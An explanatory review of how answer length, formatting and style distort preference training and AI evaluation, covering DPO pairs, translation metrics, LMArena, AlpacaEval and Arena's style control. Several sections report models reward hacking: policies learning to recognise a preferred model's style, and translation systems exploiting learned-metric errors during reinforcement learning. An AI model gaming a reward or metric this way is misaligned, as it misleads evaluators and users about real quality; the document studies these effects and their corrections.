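To avoid paying for votes or a judge, some developers build DPO pairs from the answers of two models in the same family and treat the larger model's answer as preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can teach a policy to recognise the larger model's style.

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share p₁ of its answers and the smaller model in a share p₂, independently for each prompt. Someone who sees only the bold text picks the answer that has it, or guesses if both or neither do. The chance of picking the preferred answer is

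p₁(1 − p₂) + ½[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂)

If 80% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected answers contain bold text, bold text alone identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time, and adding more pairs from the same two models won't change this. A dataset-wide average can also hide the problem. If those shares hold for maths but are reversed for coding, and each subject supplies half the prompts, bold text predicts nothing overall. A policy that can distinguish maths from coding could still exploit the pattern by using bold text in maths and avoiding it in coding.

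Drawing answers from many models weakens the signal, because answers from the model with the more distinctive style are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. The signal persists if better models generally share a style, such as writing longer answers.

Curci and colleagues tested this with prompts from an existing dataset, in which several models had answered the prompts and an automatic judge had ranked the answers. Training OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. When they replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, the average change across the pairs they tried was −0.14 points.

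Length may explain some of this. The larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of cases for the Qwen pairs and 87% for the Gemma pair, while in the original data the preferred answer was longer in 55% of cases. But the larger OLMo 2 models wrote the longer answer less than half the time, and data from these pairs also led to weak results. A simple classifier that saw only formatting features of maths answers ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

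During training, policies ordered the single-pair data correctly more often than the original data, by about 27%, although their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. But part of the gap could arise simply because a judge's verdicts are noisy, while a rule that always prefers the same model is consistent and so easier to learn.

The researchers tested the explanation indirectly, because they did not remove the style features and retrain. They drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark results, without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four policies, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for a Gemma model, but stayed well below those from the judged data. This supports the view that variety among the models helps, but the larger gains from the judged data may also reflect the judge's ability to assess individual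 answers. No human voted in any of these comparisons, so they show how style can distort preference training without any bias in human taste.

### Does length still track correctness?

In optimised models, longer answers still tend to contain more correct information, but the evidence doesn't support treating length as a sign that an answer is more accurate. The results depend on the task and on whether accuracy is measured by the number of correct statements, the proportion of statements that are correct, or the correctness of the final answer.

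*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. About 94.5% of the factual statements were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, the figure fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

If the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains about 4.8 times as many true statements as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones. About 89% of the statements added between 200 and 500 words would be correct. The added errors may be acceptable to someone who wants a full account, but not to someone who needs only the basic facts. The study did not measure how much of the relevant information each biography covered.

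The researchers also tested why precision fell. They changed a correct first sentence into a false one and let the model continue, but the later sentences were about as accurate as before. A longer preceding section on another topic also made little difference. Splitting 400 words between two topics instead of using them all on one raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. This supports their explanation that the model runs out of reliable knowledge about the topic. If so, a reward that lengthens every answer would do the most damage on obscure topics.

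In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems with a single correct answer and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then reran seven of the models on those 115 problems with instructions to be brief, such as a 50-word limit for maths. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% for the four larger models and fell by 3.1 percentage points for the three smaller ones. The table shows the smaller models' lead, which is negative where the larger models did better.

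| Benchmark | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths knowledge) | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

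Brevity helped the larger models relative to the smaller ones on four benchmarks, but not on BoolQ. Hakim suggests that extra text helps on BoolQ because the model must connect several sentences of a passage. However, the change of 0.8 points on 34 problems is too small to show that brevity did harm. Accuracy fell for both the larger and smaller models under a third prompt that allowed only a final answer, which is clearer evidence of harm and suggests that some written reasoning is useful.

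The main result probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim selected problems on which the large models had done badly, so almost any change of prompt would probably improve their results and worsen the small models' results. A control prompt that changed the wording without limiting the length would have shown how much of the gain came from this selection. Hakim also acknowledges choosing large models that were especially prone to long, mistaken reasoning, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

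Hakim suspects that preference training taught the large models to write too much, because annotators reward thoroughness and larger models are better at being thorough. The experiment did not test this. A test would need to compare the same model before and after preference training, with and without a length limit, on problems chosen without regard to which models fail them.

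## What happens when developers compete on a public metric

A flawed public metric is harder to replace than a developer's own flawed reward model, because many developers optimise for it at once, and a high rank brings publicity whether or not the answers have improved. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long experience of this problem, having compared systems on shared scores since the early 2000s.

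### BLEU, ROUGE and learned metrics

BLEU scores a machine translation by the share of its words and short phrases that also appear in a human translation, called the reference. A system could raise this share by outputting only words likely to match, so BLEU lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, originally measured the share of a reference summary's wording that appears in the system's summary. A longer summary can raise this share just by including more words.

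Suppose the reference is "the storm closed the airport". The summary "the storm closed every school and the airport" contains all five words of the reference, so it gets full marks for single-word overlap, even if the claim about schools is false. "The storm shut the airport" is just as good as the reference but matches only four words.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to maximise ROUGE. Its ROUGE scores on news articles rose, but people found its summaries less readable than those of a model trained in the ordinary way on human summaries. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training kept part of the ROUGE gain and also improved readability. The ordinary training probably worked like a KL penalty, keeping the model's text close to normal prose.

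Metrics can also look more reliable than they are. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that a few very bad translation systems can make a metric's correlation with human judgement look much stronger. Among the best systems, the correlation can be weak or even negative, although Mathur and colleagues attribute part of this to the instability of correlations among small groups of similar systems. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across all systems, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.96. If quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points among the leading systems, whose developers are competing for first place, the correlation within that group is 0.55.

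Later metrics used language models to score a text without a reference. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) found evidence that such metrics for summaries and dialogue relied on word overlap, length and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The summary metrics often misranked the most advanced systems of the time. A plausible reason is that summaries copied from the article are rarely false, so overlap is a useful sign of accuracy until better systems start to paraphrase. Durmus and colleagues reduced the errors with a metric designed to avoid the spurious features.

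### Choosing translations with the metric that scores them

Translation researchers now rely heavily on learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Developers also use these metrics to improve their systems. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where a metric influences a system's output and the same metric, or a related one, is then used to evaluate it.

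One common case is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a relative of best-of-n. The system generates several candidate translations, scores each one against the others with a metric, and keeps the one with the best average score. Pombal and colleagues applied this method to Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, using 20 candidates per passage. The table shows results for English to Chinese, where the distortion was largest. Higher scores are better, and chrF measures overlap in short character sequences.

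| Metric used to choose the translation | COMET | BLEURT (another learned metric) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

When a learned metric was used to choose the translations, scores on that metric rose while scores on the other three fell. The chosen translations weren't necessarily worse, since earlier studies found that people tend to prefer translations chosen this way, and word overlap is a crude measure. But the gain on the metric used for selection overstates the improvement. At WMT 2024, an annual translation competition, a Tower-v2 system that used COMET to choose translations came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human evaluators.

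Automatic judges had the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate text, to choose among Chinese-to-English translations. The average score Prometheus 2 gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the score on COMET, a separate translation metric, fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Weaker optimisation did less harm. Pombal and colleagues also used metrics to select training data, taking the 80,000 best-scoring examples from a pool of 10 million. A model trained on the examples a metric selected scored higher on that metric than a model trained on random examples, but it also scored higher on most of the other metrics. With data chosen by CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, even BLEU rose from 21.70 to 26.16.

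One precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used CometKiwi only for selection, evaluated the results with five other metrics, and added human evaluation for English to Japanese. Human evaluation matters because learned metrics often share training data and architecture, so they may share errors. When Pombal and colleagues compared the COMET-optimised Tower system with its competitors, two other learned metrics agreed with human rankings no better than COMET did.

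Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a statistical model to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET had not helped to choose, and replaced the optimised system's COMET scores with the model's predictions. On a measure of agreement with human rankings where 1 is perfect, the corrected scores reached 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. The gain was larger among high-quality systems alone (0.685 compared with 0.678), and some other versions of the correction did better. Still, the small gain in the main test suggests that a good correction is hard to build from metrics with similar weaknesses.

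The organisers of the 2025 competition, which had 36 teams, faced the same difficulty. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three trained metrics with two language models as judges, partly to limit the effect of optimising for any one metric. They warn that some participants had optimised for these metrics and that some had used the judges' prompt as a reward during training. The scores of two English-to-Egyptian Arabic systems show how much the choice of metric can matter.

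| Metric or judge | Shy-hunyuan-MT (7 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT, the smaller system, above Gemini, while both judges scored Gemini higher. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and Gemini eighth. The usual metrics are unproven on Bhojpuri, so the organisers scored that language only by character overlap with human references. Gemini came first there and Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35. These scores don't show that Shy-hunyuan-MT exploited the metrics, because Kocmi and colleagues do not name the systems that had optimised for them, and a small model may know less Bhojpuri. But the scores illustrate why the organisers called the ranking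 preliminary and planned to replace it with one based on human evaluation.

Training a system directly against a learned metric can exploit the metric's errors more thoroughly than using the metric to choose among a few candidates. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects translations that MetricX scores wrongly and reports that such errors lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

### Llama 4 on Arena

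Chatbot Arena uses human voters instead of a learned metric. The organisation behind it was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena, and Meta highlighted its performance there in the press release, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on April 12.

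In the more than 2,000 comparisons LMArena published, the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

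Meta had not clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the benchmark site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed reports of uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models.

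Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole difference in rank. When LMArena adjusted for them, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also reports that it lost rank after an adjustment for formatting, emojis and tone together. Emojis had almost no association with votes, so they are unlikely to have helped much. The experimental version may have had other appealing features that nobody had measured, or its answers may have been better.

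The ranks may also exaggerate the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had similar scores. The Decoder noted that some older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above widely used versions of Claude. The published ranks show that voters liked one version of Meta's model much more than the version Meta released, but they don't measure accuracy, so they don't show that the preferred version was less accurate.

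### Private tests and access to data

Meta had tried many other versions before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes and 243 models on the site. In comparisons they sampled between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. They found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard and none from academic laboratories. A developer did not have to publish the scores of its private variants, so it could test many and release only the best.

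Both sides of the resulting dispute had interests at stake, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

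Testing many variants can raise the best score by chance, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues showed this on the live site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This supports Singh and colleagues' argument, since a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

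The size of the benefit is more disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

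A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate for identical variants. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then score about 14 points too high on average. An error of this size can change a model's rank, but it raises the model's predicted chance of beating an equal competitor only from 50% to 52%. The error also shrinks as new votes arrive.

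When a developer's variants really differ, new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the best one. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals for these scores also overlap slightly, but a developer's candidates will often differ in ways that voters notice. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

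This argument assumes that voters prefer the better model. If one of 27 variants wins because its answers are longer and more confident, its score will stay high however many votes it receives. Private testing then works like best-of-n sampling with human votes as the proxy for quality, and the developer can select a model that suits voters' tastes without knowing what those tastes are.

Developers also learn about voters from the prompts. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, while developers whose models run elsewhere could request 20% of the data involving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. LMArena complained that the paper had understated the share of open models, which LMArena's own statistics put at 40.9%. The paper's combined figure is close to that, at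 38.6%, with 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download and 8.9% for fully open-source models. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether it is fair for a few large companies to receive so much of the data.

Past prompts are useful partly because users repeat them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from Chatbot Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit of such data, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of data from the site. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

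| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain in the paper's summary. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't apply to the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the site's. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and it could be weaker for models trained on data from the site. The experiment didn't measure how many human votes the same model would win.

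It also doesn't show why the model improved. The new data may have taught the model to handle the kinds of questions the site's users ask, which would be a real improvement for them, or it may have taught the model to write in a style that GPT-4o favours. The MMLU scores give little evidence of harm, since the version trained on the most site data lost only 0.6 points. They suggest that the gain was specific to the site's kind of questions, although a multiple-choice test would miss many improvements in writing or conversation.

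After the dispute, LMArena planned to state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This addresses the problem of developers selecting a variant that scored high by chance, but they still have an incentive to appeal to voters' tastes. LMArena did not adopt the proposal by Singh and colleagues to publish the scores of all private variants, which would have let outsiders see which features the winning variants shared.

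### Has length become a weaker predictor of votes?

If developers compete by making their models' answers longer, the prediction by Dubois and colleagues implies that length should become less useful for predicting votes. Arena's analyses allow a partial test of this. Arena adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates a coefficient for each.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
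|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The August figures come from LMSYS and the April figures from Chen and colleagues. LMSYS says that it normalised the features but not how. If it measured them in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its opponent has a predicted chance of winning of

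1 / (1 + e^−0.249) ≈ 56%

in an otherwise even pair. The April coefficient also gives 56%. The formatting coefficients are so small that none moves the chance of winning by more than one percentage point. This differs from the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, where bold text was a slightly stronger predictor than length, so the relative importance of these features depends on the site or on how researchers measure them.

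The small drop in the length coefficient is weak evidence of a decline, because Chen and colleagues also adjusted for emojis and tone, which can change the estimate for length even if voters' behaviour stays the same. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the organisation's style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time. They were stable despite a redesign of the site and a growing share of coding and other difficult prompts. There was no sign during this period of the sharp decline expected under the hypothesis.

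This is not necessarily a refutation. The analyses cover less than a year, and the first came more than a year after the site opened in 2023, by which time length may already have lost some of its predictive value.

The regression also gives each model its own score. If a model always writes 200 words more than its competitors and wins votes because of it, most of that advantage goes into the model's score. The length coefficient depends mainly on whether a model does better when its answer is longer than usual relative to the opponent's. All developers could lengthen their answers without changing this coefficient much, so it could fail to show saturation.

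Standardising the features creates another ambiguity. If answers became more alike in length, so that the standard deviation of the length difference fell by half while the coefficient stayed at 0.249, voters would be responding twice as strongly to the same difference in length. To separate a change in voters' taste from a change in the answers, Arena would have to publish the standard deviation with the coefficient, or run the randomised trials of length and formatting that LMSYS said in 2024 it hoped to conduct.

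Length may have become a worse sign of quality even if voters respond to it as they did before, because they can keep rewarding padding. Arena's coefficients measure only how length relates to votes, so they can't show whether its relationship to quality has weakened.

Testing that would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on votes. Arena may now have a partial one. According to Mehr News Agency's Persian-language article *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Arena added a factuality index in 2026, for which it extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. If Arena published factuality and length for the same answers over several years, researchers could see whether the relationship between them changes.

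### Predicting votes before they arrive

Developers now use Arena's evaluations during development as well as after release. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and by December 2025 customers' use of the service had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million. The evaluations give companies more feedback on what users like and make it easier to optimise for their votes.

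In 2026 Arena also introduced AutoEval, which predicts a new model's score before people have voted on it. Arena says the system uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. Arena takes prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. It then combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour, whereas collecting human votes takes days.

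Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The predicted ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the human-vote ranking. A correlation across models of very different strength can hide errors among the best, as *Tangled up in BLEU* showed for translation, but Arena also reports results for individual pairs. When two models' human scores differed by more than 10 points, AutoEval identified the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time, and when they differed by more than 15 points, it always did. These are good results, though they come from the organisation that built the system.

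The test used models that developers presumably had not optimised against AutoEval. Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising candidates from a large pool before a full evaluation, which would mean selecting models for high predictions. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates whose true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and AutoEval adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The candidate with the highest prediction would appear about 18 points better than average but would really be about 9 points better. The developer would still gain from choosing it, and human votes would later correct the estimate.

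Training a policy against the reward model could cause larger errors. Arena doesn't say that it gives developers access to the reward model for this purpose, but a developer could train a similar one on the 140,000 conversations with votes that LMArena released in 2025. The policy might then produce answers unlike any in the voting data, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. A correlation of 0.98 among ordinary models is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate for such answers. Arena updates its reward model as users' preferences and the models change, which could correct some of these errors, but only after people have voted on enough of the new answers.

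Arena could test this by adapting an experiment it has already run. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO against nine reward models and collecting 12,190 human votes on the results. Arena could repeat the experiment with AutoEval's reward model, increasing the optimisation pressure in steps, to see when the predicted scores stop matching the votes. Checking the facts in the same answers would show whether accuracy starts to fall before that point.

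Human votes provide some protection against models that exploit errors specific to the reward model. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough people have voted, so these models should fall in the ranking. But if the reward model favours long answers because voters do, the votes will confirm its predictions, even when the extra length makes the answers no better.

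## Adjusting evaluations for length and style

The operator of a leaderboard can try to remove the influence of length from its scores without changing the judge, the voters or the answers, usually with regression. The operator estimates how much differences in length contributed to past verdicts, then calculates what the scores would have been if the answers had been equally long.

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, and its instructions resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. Leaving length uncontrolled was sensible for a tool that had to predict human preferences, since people favoured longer answers too. But once developers competed on AlpacaEval, they could raise their scores by making their models more verbose.

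Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model could gain this way by adding one sentence to its prompt, asking either for as much detail as possible or for the most concise answer that still contained all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its win rate with its ordinary prompt is 50% by definition. That rate rose to 64.3% when the model was asked for detail and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above GPT-4's 23.6% with an ordinary prompt.

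### The length-controlled win rate

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an instruction x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the answer of model m to that of the baseline b is

P(m beats b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The sum inside the logistic function has three terms:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
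- **Length:** Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results.
- **Instruction:** γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. The baseline may be better at coding than at other tasks, for example.

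Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero, as if the two responses were equally long, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length weight φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of about 55%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, which gives a corrected win rate of about 40%, so the regression predicts that the model would lose most comparisons at equal length. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 59%, and the corrected one would stay at 40%.

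The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all the models together, then fit the other weights separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of existing ones. They also penalise large values of φ, the weight on length, so that the regression attributes a model's results to the model itself before it attributes them to length.

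### Results on AlpacaEval

The correction made win rates much less sensitive to the added sentence. The table shows 2024 results for four of the six models tested.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
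| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points by giving more detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 8.6 points by being concise, compared with 6.4 points before the correction, although its win rate was much higher to begin with. The remaining differences may come from a flaw in the correction or from real differences in quality, since a concise answer can omit something useful. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it included no independent measure of quality.

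The correction also changed the ranking, mostly in favour of proprietary models with shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose five places as its win rate went from 29.0% to 40.4%. Its answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's.

The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences. One was a Mistral model that the AI company Snorkel had trained with DPO. Its answers, each the best of 16 samples, were 28% longer than the baseline's, and its raw win rate of 34.9% put it above Claude 3 Opus. The correction lowered its win rate to 30.0%, and it fell eight places.

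Dubois and colleagues consider these changes consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The developers may not have intended this, because training against a reward model can lengthen answers even when nobody is targeting a particular benchmark.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models that both had ranked. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07 in a bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data. This is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

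Higher agreement with Arena also does not prove that a metric measures quality better. Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for style, so the ranking included voters' preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Removing the judge's preference for length improved agreement with voters who also prefer longer answers, possibly because the judge's preference was much stronger than theirs. If the judge gave a long answer three extra points and voters gave it one, ignoring length would leave a gap of one point, while keeping the judge's bonus would leave a gap of two.

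### Style control on Arena

LMSYS applied a similar method to human votes in August 2024. It added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ values are their weights. LMSYS estimates the weights and the models' scores s together, then ranks the models by s alone.

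Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers:

z = normalise( (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B) )

Before normalisation, Arena's formula gives a length difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula treats both pairs alike because it uses the absolute difference, which is 20 tokens in each case. Arena also uses the same length weight for every model, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each.

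If one unit of z is a standard deviation, the length weight of 0.249 equals about 43 Elo points. A model whose answers were on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would therefore lose about 43 points of its advantage after the adjustment.

A feature's weight can depend heavily on which others are in the regression. When LMSYS included only formatting, lists had a weight of 0.111. When it added length, this fell to 0.031, and the weights for headings and bold text also fell by roughly half or more. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the earlier weight for lists had included part of the association between length and votes. Adding formatting to a regression with only length changed the weight for length much less, from 0.267 to 0.249. But that weight may also reflect something LMSYS did not measure, such as useful detail.

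The choice of features also affects the ranking, as these examples from the overall leaderboard show.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
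| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell furthest, from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone raised the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro two places, adjusting for formatting alone lowered it three, and adjusting for both left its rank unchanged. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. These results helped explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had ranked higher than its reputation among users suggested, and Claude lower. However, agreement with a model's reputation is weak evidence that the adjustment is right, because reputations are also biased.

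### Style control in 2026

Arena still uses style control on some of its leaderboards. The leaderboard history it released in April 2026 included versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version each for web development, images and video. LMArena published the code for its rankings in December 2025, including the extension that applies style control, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it releases.

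According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has logged every update to its ranking method since July 2025. The log, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), lists one change to style control from July 2025 to late October 2026. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was the default for chat.

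Votes on search answers also depend on features that style control omits. *Search Arena* (2026) found that the number of citations influenced users' preferences even when the cited content did not directly support the claims. Adjusting for length, headings, bold text and lists could leave most of this effect in place.

In May 2026, Arena used the same kind of regression to correct two other biases. It had begun turning some conversations with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias in its text, vision, search and document rankings.

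The adjustment for position is easier to justify than the one for length. If the site assigns positions at random, an answer on the left is no better on average than one on the right, so any advantage it has is a bias. Length depends on the model that wrote the answer, and a longer answer may contain more useful information, so its advantage may not be entirely a bias.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality index, which adds a measure of accuracy instead of subtracting the effect of style. Arena had checked more than two million claims in answers from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. The index combines the results with human votes in one Bradley-Terry model and gives factuality 25% of the weight by default. It can lower the score of a model that makes short, confident mistakes, which style control would not do. It offers less protection against padding,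 since true but unnecessary statements could still win votes.

### What the regression identifies

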